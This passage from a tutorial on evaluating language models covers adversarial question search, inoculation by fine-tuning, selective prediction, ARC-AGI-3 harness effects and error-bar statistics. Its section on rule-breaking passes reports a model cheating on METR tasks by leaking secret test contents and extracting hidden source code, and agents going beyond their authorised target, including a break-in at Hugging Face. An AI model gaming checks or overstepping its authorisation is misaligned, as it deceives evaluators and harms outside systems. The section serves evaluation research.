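where *p̂*(*v*) is the share of new questions built on *v* that the target failed, *N*(*v*) is the number of such questions, *N*(*u*) is the same count for the question from which *v* came, and β sets how much the program favours less explored questions. With β = 0.5 and *N*(*u*) = 100, a question with a 50% failure rate after 20 tries scores 0.74, and one with a 30% rate after four tries scores 0.84. The program therefore explores the second.

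It then groups the failures by topic and error type. To describe a group, a language model compares typical failures with similar questions that the target answered correctly, which helps show where the weakness ends. *ProbeAgent* (2026) applies the idea to agents and uses executable tests to examine possible causes of a failure.

Huang and colleagues report an error rate for each of 12 target models, but each model faced different questions, which the search had adapted to that model's weaknesses. When the search started from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the error rate was 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 65% for GPT-4o-mini. When it started from any of the other four benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini had the higher rate. The search found many failures, but these rates are poor evidence of which model is better.

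A search guided by high failure rates will also pick up some failures that were due to chance. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured this effect in a benchmark that compares agents' results with and without added "skills". In cases selected because the skill seemed to do harm, the average loss was 56.2 points in the trials used for selection but 9.9 points in separate trials. To find out how common a suspected weakness is, an evaluator can write new items that test for it without looking at the target model's answers, then count the model's failures on all of them.

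## Testing on unfamiliar situations and for new kinds of limitation

A fixed hard set covers only weaknesses that its designers suspected or found by searching. Even for those weaknesses, the score doesn't show why a system failed or whether it could have withheld its wrong answers. The score can also miss a fault entirely if the faulty behaviour passes the test.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score may come from a weakness in the model or from a gap in its training data, as with HANS. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, try to tell the two apart by giving the model a small dose of the challenge set, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a little of a pathogen:

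1. Train the model on the ordinary training data and test it on both the ordinary and the challenge test sets.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge items that are not in the challenge test set. Stop when the model's score on a separate set of ordinary items has not improved for five passes through the data.
3. Test the model again on both sets.

If *s*ₒ and *s*ₕ are the ordinary and hard-set scores before the extra training, and *s*ₕ′ is the hard-set score after it, then

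$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{s_h'-s_h}{s_o-s_h}.$$

Suppose a model starts with 85 on the ordinary set and 60 on the challenge set. These invented scores illustrate the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Ordinary score after | Challenge score after | How Liu and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 85 | 83 | The ordinary training data lacked variety |
| Neither score changes much | 85 | 61 | The model itself has a weakness |
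| The ordinary score falls | 74 | 83 | The two sets conflict in some way, for example in their mix of labels |

The model closes 92% of the gap in both the first and last rows, so an evaluator also has to look at the ordinary score.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five inference challenge sets, using the models ESIM and DA, and on Adversarial SQuAD, using BiDAF and another reading-comprehension model, QANet. All three outcomes occurred:

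| Challenge set | How it differs from ordinary items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | The same |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little improvement, ordinary score unchanged |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little improvement, ordinary score unchanged |
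| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | ESIM closes the whole gap with 100 examples and DA with 750, but their ordinary scores fall substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A distracting sentence at the end | BiDAF closes over 60% of the gap with 400 examples, but its ordinary score falls by 7% |

A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that the word-overlap and negation sets are probably hard because of easily filled gaps in that data, rather than because the models can't handle the meaning. On the negation set, however, the models may only have learned to ignore the stock phrase "and false is not true", which has no bearing on the rest of the sentence. They may still misread a negation that matters.

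The numerical reasoning result looked too good, since a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues checked the data and found that a program with three simple rules could label more than 80% of the items correctly. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". A model that learns this rule gets a third of the dataset right without doing any calculation, but the rule is wrong for ordinary sentences. Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw. Its distracting sentence always comes last, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph, even in ordinary paragraphs where that sentence contains the answer.

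The results for spelling errors are better evidence of a weakness in the model. A version of ESIM that also processed each word letter by letter improved no more than the original, so the problem is not limited to how the model represents whole words. The length mismatch results are less informative because ESIM's score was initially only 2.5% lower on that set.

The number of training examples affects the conclusion, so Liu and colleagues repeated their tests with different numbers. BERT scored 100% on HANS after training on 30,000 similar examples, but it might have looked incapable after training on a few hundred. The method also needs a reasonable balance of labels. In one challenge set about antonyms, every item is a contradiction, so a model would learn to answer "contradiction" every time.

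### When the model cannot be retrained

Many evaluators can only send prompts to a model that a company runs, so they cannot fine-tune it. Liu and colleagues regard fine-tuning as one way to inoculate a model and expect that there are others. The closest substitute is to put a few solved challenge items in the prompt and test the model again on the original and challenge sets. Solved items also show the model the expected answer format, so the evaluator should compare the result with a prompt that contains the same number of solved ordinary items. If both prompts raise the challenge score equally, the format probably caused the difficulty. If neither does, the evidence for a lasting weakness is weaker than after fine-tuning, because a few examples in a prompt may teach a model less than training would.

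Another option is to keep the items and change part of the test set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a second test of the same model with two settings enabled. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, which the official set-up discarded after each action. The other summarised old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. The model scored 38.3% in this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

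That suggests lost notes caused much of the first failure. The size of the effect is uncertain because 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI reports tripled scores in its title. The figures may come from different sets of games. OpenAI also changed both settings together, so the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Declining to answer

Some failures do little harm if the system declines to answer and passes the question to a person. Evaluators call this selective prediction. The system gives each answer a confidence score *c*, and answers only if *c* is at least some threshold γ. Two measures describe the result:

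$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\#\{\text{questions answered}\}}{\#\{\text{questions}\}},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\#\{\text{questions answered wrongly}\}}{\#\{\text{questions answered}\}}.$$

Take two invented systems and 100 questions:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong | 40 | 7 |
| Not answered | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 58% |
| Coverage | 100% | 65% |
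| Selective risk | 40% | 10.8% |
| Points, if each error costs one | 20 | 51 |

X has the higher accuracy because accuracy counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, Y scores 51 and X scores 20. If each error loses λ points, X scores 60 − 40λ and Y scores 58 − 7λ, so Y is ahead whenever λ is above about 0.06. X is the better choice only where errors do almost no harm or refusals do a lot. With λ = 1, X would catch up only if each unanswered question lost about 0.89 points.

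The penalty for an error, λ, also determines when a system should answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when an error loses one point and 90% when it loses nine.

A model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as one about news articles or trivia. BERT's probability for its top answer was a good guide to whether the answer was correct on SQuAD but was too high on the other questions, so BERT answered too many of them instead of declining.

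To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model, a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its only inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. The training examples included some from outside SQuAD, but never from the dataset used in the test. These are averages over 20 combinations of datasets:

| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
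|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on a second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| A perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Accuracy is measured only on the questions that the system answers, so 80% accuracy is a selective risk of 20%. The last row shows the coverage possible if every right answer got a higher confidence score than every wrong one. Its coverage at 80% accuracy is 74.9%, so BERT was right on about 60% of all the questions (80% of 74.9 is 59.9). The calibrator added less than a third of the coverage that better confidence scores could have added at 80% accuracy, and an even smaller share at 90%.

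Kamath and colleagues also ran BERT 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the probabilities. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 57.5% without a calibrator, but this method takes 30 times as long and requires access to the model's internals.

Coverage at a fixed accuracy depends on a single threshold. To summarise all thresholds, Kamath and colleagues plot risk against coverage and report the area under the curve, where lower is better. Both measures depend only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. A system that gives every right answer a confidence of 99% and every wrong answer 98% is badly overconfident, but it ranks its answers perfectly, so setting the threshold at 98.5% would remove every error.

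They would have to find that threshold first. The published coverage of 56.1% is the most that the system could answer at 80% accuracy, and finding the threshold that achieves it requires the gold labels of the test questions. In use, a developer has to choose the threshold in advance, and accuracy may fall below 80% if the questions then become less familiar. Researchers are still studying how to choose it, for example in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026). For a hard test, an evaluator can set the threshold on ordinary questions and then report coverage and risk on both the ordinary and the hard questions. The system has become less useful if it answers fewer of the hard questions at the same risk, and unsafe to rely on if it answers just as many at a much higher risk.

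In selective prediction, a system should decline the questions it would get wrong, so the right response depends on the system. This also differs from spotting unanswerable questions, which some tests include. Nobody could answer these from the given passage, so the right response is the same for every system.

Chat models can decline a question by saying so, but frequent refusals alone don't show good judgement. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B declined nearly every SimpleQA question. If the subset on which they counted its refusals was typical, its selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those it did give, was above 80%.

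### Scoring unfamiliar environments

All of these tests use familiar types of question. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model also has to work out what the task is. Each environment is a turn-based game, divided into levels and played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the model the rules, the effect of each action or the goal. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for official evaluations, and 55 private games for competitions.

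The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the formula. For a completed level ℓ, with *h* the baseline number of actions and *a* the model's number, the level score is

$$S_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right),$$

and unfinished levels score zero. If the model completes the first *k* of a game's *n* levels, the game score is

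$$\min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right).$$

Later levels have more weight because each level's weight is its number. Here is an invented game with five levels, of which the model completes three:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
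| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | not finished | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | not finished | 0 |

The game score is (1 + 0.5 + 1.92)/15, or about 23%, although the model finished 60% of the levels. Even with perfect efficiency, it could have scored at most 6/15, or 40%, without finishing a fourth level.

Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error heavily. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between actions does not affect the score. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle values when there are two. It excludes players who gave up, so on a hard level it reflects the more successful players.

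### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one official test and 99.9% in another. The scale described in the article was somewhat stricter, with the second-best of ten players as the baseline and no extra credit for beating it, but that can't account for the increase.

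The two tests used the same model and the same semi-private games but different harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built. Astra's scores at several levels of reasoning effort were:

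| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are the best in each column, so they also differ in reasoning effort. At the same effort, scores differed by 36 to 80 points between the two harnesses. More effort raised scores greatly with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other, where they were already close to the maximum.

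ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

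Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated example, which compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

A score near 100% also doesn't show how many fewer actions a model used than the baseline, because the level score stops rising once the reduction reaches about 7% (1/0.93² is about 1.15). With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. *VISTA* reports total actions because the score doesn't capture reductions this large.

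Astra learned the games from less experience than people needed, but counting only actions also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra's 62.7% score cost $26,098, or about $475 per game if that covered one attempt at each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game, before bonuses.

### How long a situation stays unfamiliar

The games in the official test are unpublished, but their format is now well known. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives this as a possible reason why Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, almost four times the previous record. Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the actual games.

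Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles. A couple of games can't settle whether such training is the explanation, but a benchmark of new situations needs to be compared with games in a format that developers have not seen.

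Human help can also make a situation less new. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder takes this to mean that perceiving the game does not hold models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception affects results on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. The two views may be compatible, because the harness could have helped the model perceive the game it was built for.

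The result is evidence that Astra can learn such games from little experience, which no model could do six months earlier. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Passes that break the rules

Software tasks give a model other ways to pass, because the model runs code on a computer that may also hold the tests or the answers. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

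GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
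|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 40 properly, passes 30 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts (40 of 70) and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first rule and shorter under the other two. If the model cheats on many long tasks, the choice of rule can change the horizon a lot.

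Each rule suits a different claim. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to hand over work and get a legitimate solution, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the checks by any means. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. This exclusion also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

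METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons as long as 270 hours, and even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detects cheating, since any cheating attempt it misses still counts as a success. The wording of the prompts and instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

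The original pass-or-fail score counted successful cheats as passes. As with refusals in question answering, adding a third category solves part of the problem. An evaluator can report the shares of tasks that a model solved within the rules, passed by breaking them, and failed. Two models with the same pass rate could then have very different results. To find a new kind of fault, the evaluator has to read records of what the models did. If the records of earlier runs still exist, the evaluator can then rescore those runs with the new category.

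A serious fault may justify its own test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The test covers one kind of overreach in situations modelled on a known incident, so the 0% is weak evidence about other kinds.

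In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks have no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results concern judgement, which a time horizon based on automatically checked software tasks could easily fail to measure.

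The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Such an index ranks models against one another, so even the top model may not be good enough for a particular job.

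## Uncertainty and what to report

If an evaluator had written different items for a hard set, or if the developer had trained the same model again, the score would probably have been different. Evaluators express this uncertainty as a standard error (SE), the typical distance between a score and the value that they want to estimate. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For an accuracy *p̂* on *n* items, the usual formula is

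$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

An interval based on this formula is reliable only if there are many items and they are independent. Hard sets often fail both conditions.

### Small sets

Gupta and colleagues' double-negation score probably comes from 26 right answers out of 28. For that count, the usual formula gives an interval of 83% to 102%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. If all 28 answers had been right, the formula would have given an interval of zero width.

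Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known true accuracies. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that justifies the formula for large samples.) With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for *z* = 1.96 is

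$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 26 right answers out of 28, it runs from 77% to 98%.

### Items from the same template

Suppose a test has 200 templates with 10 fillings each, and a model gets 80% of the 2,000 items right. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points. But a model that gets one filling of a template wrong will probably get others wrong too, so ten fillings provide less information than ten unrelated items.

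The within-template correlation ρ measures how similar the results are. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the model always gets either all the fillings of a template right or all of them wrong. With *m* items per template, the variance of the score grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

$$\mathrm{deff}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}\cdot\mathrm{deff}}.$$

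If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the standard error is 2.1 points. The 95% interval is 76% to 84% instead of 78% to 82%, and the 2,000 items give about as much precision as 364 independent ones. Writing 100 fillings for each template would reduce the standard error only to 2.0 points, while doubling the number of templates would reduce it to 1.5.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with one small model on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each grade-school maths problem. The correlation between versions of the same problem was about 0.74. Across repeated samples of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The usual intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true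 score only about half the time. The correlation between items from a common source can be much lower, and was typically only about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software repository.

An evaluator can allow for the correlation without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2},$$

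where *s*ᵢ꜀ is the score on item *i* of cluster *c* and *s̄* is the average score. A cluster can be a template, a passage or an original item with its altered versions. If a model fails most items in a cluster, the deviations add up before the formula squares them, which raises the standard error. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points where the usual formula gave 0.44.

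Another method is to resample whole clusters many times and measure how much the score varies. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of belief revision, did this because its 2,415 items came from only 221 stories. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

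Neither method works well with few clusters. When Qiu resampled templates in sets with only ten, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all the coding tasks came from one repository, the intervals never contained it, because there was no other repository to compare. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the usual interval by the square root of the design effect worked much better, with 93% to 98% coverage on the maths problems, though coverage fell to 76% for pass@16 with ten templates.

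### The population behind the interval

These calculations assume that the evaluator wants to generalise to other templates of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the items in the test. If only those items matter, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report should state which accuracy the interval is for.

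The wider population is difficult to define for a hard set because its templates were chosen on purpose. At best, the interval covers other templates that could have been written in the same way.

Repeated answers to the same question don't count as new items. Miller advises averaging the scores for each question before calculating the standard error over questions. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, using four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the overall score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce this noise, because that changes the model's behaviour.

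### Variation across training runs

A claim about one finished model doesn't require anyone to retrain it, but a claim about an architecture or a training method does. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They performed almost identically on ordinary items but very differently on parts of HANS, the inference set that tests for shortcuts:

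| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, entailment | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailment | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Swapped subject and object (part of the previous row) | 0% | 19% | 66% |

An evaluator who trained only one copy could have reported an accuracy on swapped subjects and objects anywhere from 0%, as in the original HANS experiment, to modestly above chance. The original experiment's broader conclusion still holds, since the average of 19% is far below the 50% that guessing would give.

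Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, show that similar items cause much of this instability. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a training run gets item *i* right and 0 if not. Over many runs, the variance of accuracy on *N* items is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc})=\frac1{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i)+\frac2{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j).$$

The covariance term is large when many items switch between right and wrong together. Over ten runs of BERT, the standard deviation of accuracy on the whole of HANS was 1.51 points, but it would have been 0.10 if the items had varied independently. On MNLI, the figures were 0.24 and 0.18.

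A developer can't rely on the ordinary test score to pick a run that does well on hard sets. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on ordinary test sets rose and fell together during training, with correlations above 0.95, but were much less correlated with scores on many hard sets. They recommend reporting several runs. Even then, the average can be imprecise. McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12 points on non-entailment examples with lexical overlap, which gives the average of five runs a standard error of about 5 points.

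An average may also hide distinct kinds of result. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites evidence that the copies that did well on lexical overlap and those that used the shortcut ended up in separate regions of weight space. Reporting every run would let readers see such a split.

Some differences between training runs come from the particular test items used. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that these figures would have been 0.21 and 2.08 with unlimited test data. By this estimate, the smaller model's runs were almost equally good, while the larger model's runs differed in quality.

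### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems answer the same items, an evaluator can compare them item by item. Suppose Systems A and B both answer 500 independent items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 80 |

A scores 80% and B 76%. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the standard error of the 4-point difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.6 points, and the interval is −1 to +9. The paired version uses only the items on which the systems differ. If A alone is right on *b* items and B alone on *c*, then

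$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac1n\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

This gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval of +1 to +7, so the same data now show that A is better on items like these. The interval is narrower because the systems agree on 440 items, as difficult items tend to be difficult for both.

McNemar's test uses the same counts to calculate how often 60 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20, which is about 1% of the time. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this test for paired comparisons and Wilson intervals for single scores.

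The paired formula also gives an interval for one system's drop if every hard item has an ordinary version. If the items come in clusters, the evaluator should apply the clustered formula to the differences. *MuSeToM* tested significance by swapping the human and model scores for a whole story at a time.

A test can also be too small to detect the difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, the number of independent items must be about

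$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2},$$

where *v* is the variance of the item-by-item differences. With *v* = 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, Miller gets 969 items, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. A set of 108 items, as many as Isabelle and colleagues wrote, could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points if *v* were the same as for Systems A and B.

Comparing many systems increases the risk of a false alarm. Six equally good systems form 15 pairs, and if the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, concludes that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. For its 36 comparisons, *MuSeToM* used Holm's correction, which tests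 the smallest p-value against 0.05/36, the next against 0.05/35, and so on.

### No failures in *n* tests

If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
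| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The bound applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled. If the 300 inputs are a random sample of last month's customer questions, the bound covers questions like those, but not questions from a new group of customers or inputs from an attacker who searches for failures.

The upper bound is higher when items are related. If 300 items come from ten templates whose fillings always pass or fail together, the evaluator has effectively run ten tests, and the upper bound is 26%. The clustered formula can't account for this, because it gives a standard error of zero when every item has the same score. The evaluator has to treat each template as one test or take ρ from earlier results.

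The judge matters too. If it detects only 80% of real failures, the bound for 300 independent tests rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

### A sample report

Recent official guidance covers part of what an evaluator should report. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover red-team testing or the interpretation of results. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has a section on analysing and reporting results, but it is also about automated benchmarks. Miller suggests reporting the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error with each score.

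The report below is for an invented library assistant that answers questions about lending rules. Each question has a plain version, such as "Can I renew a book that someone else has reserved?", and a negated one, such as "Can I renew a book that no one else has reserved?" A language model judged the answers, and the evaluator corrected the scores for the model's errors. The model accepted 78.2% of the answers to negated questions, so the corrected score is (0.782 − 0.11)/(0.95 − 0.11), or 80%.

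With a within-template correlation of 0.5, the choice of templates contributes 2.6 points to the standard error of that score. The limited number of human labels contributes 1.3 points. The total standard error is √(2.6² + 1.3²), or about 2.9 points.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The September version of the assistant answers questions about lending rules less accurately when they contain a negation. |
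| Source of items | The evaluator wrote 200 templates with 10 fillings each, for 2,000 negated questions and 2,000 matching plain ones. |
| Validity check | Two librarians answered three questions from each of 210 draft templates. The evaluator dropped ten templates where either librarian disagreed with the gold answer. The librarians later read 100 apparent failures and found three wrong gold answers. |
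| Metric and denominator | Accuracy: right answers divided by all 2,000 questions of each kind. Refusals count as wrong. |
| Ordinary score | 91% on the plain questions (interval 87% to 95%) |
| Hard-set score | 80% on the negated questions (74% to 86%) |
| Drop | 11 points (6 to 16), from paired differences |
| Breakdown | 68% where the negation changes the right answer (59% to 77%) and 92% where it doesn't (86% to 98%), with 100 templates in each group |
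| Number of attempts | One answer per question, with the settings that library users get |
| Judge error | People labelled 500 answers of each kind. On negated questions, the judge accepted 95% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. On plain questions, it accepted 96% and 10%. |
| Intervals | All are 95% intervals. They allow for shared templates and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. |
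| Limits of the claim | The test covers one trained model and questions like those in the templates. It doesn't measure how often users ask such questions or how the assistant responds to deliberate attacks. |
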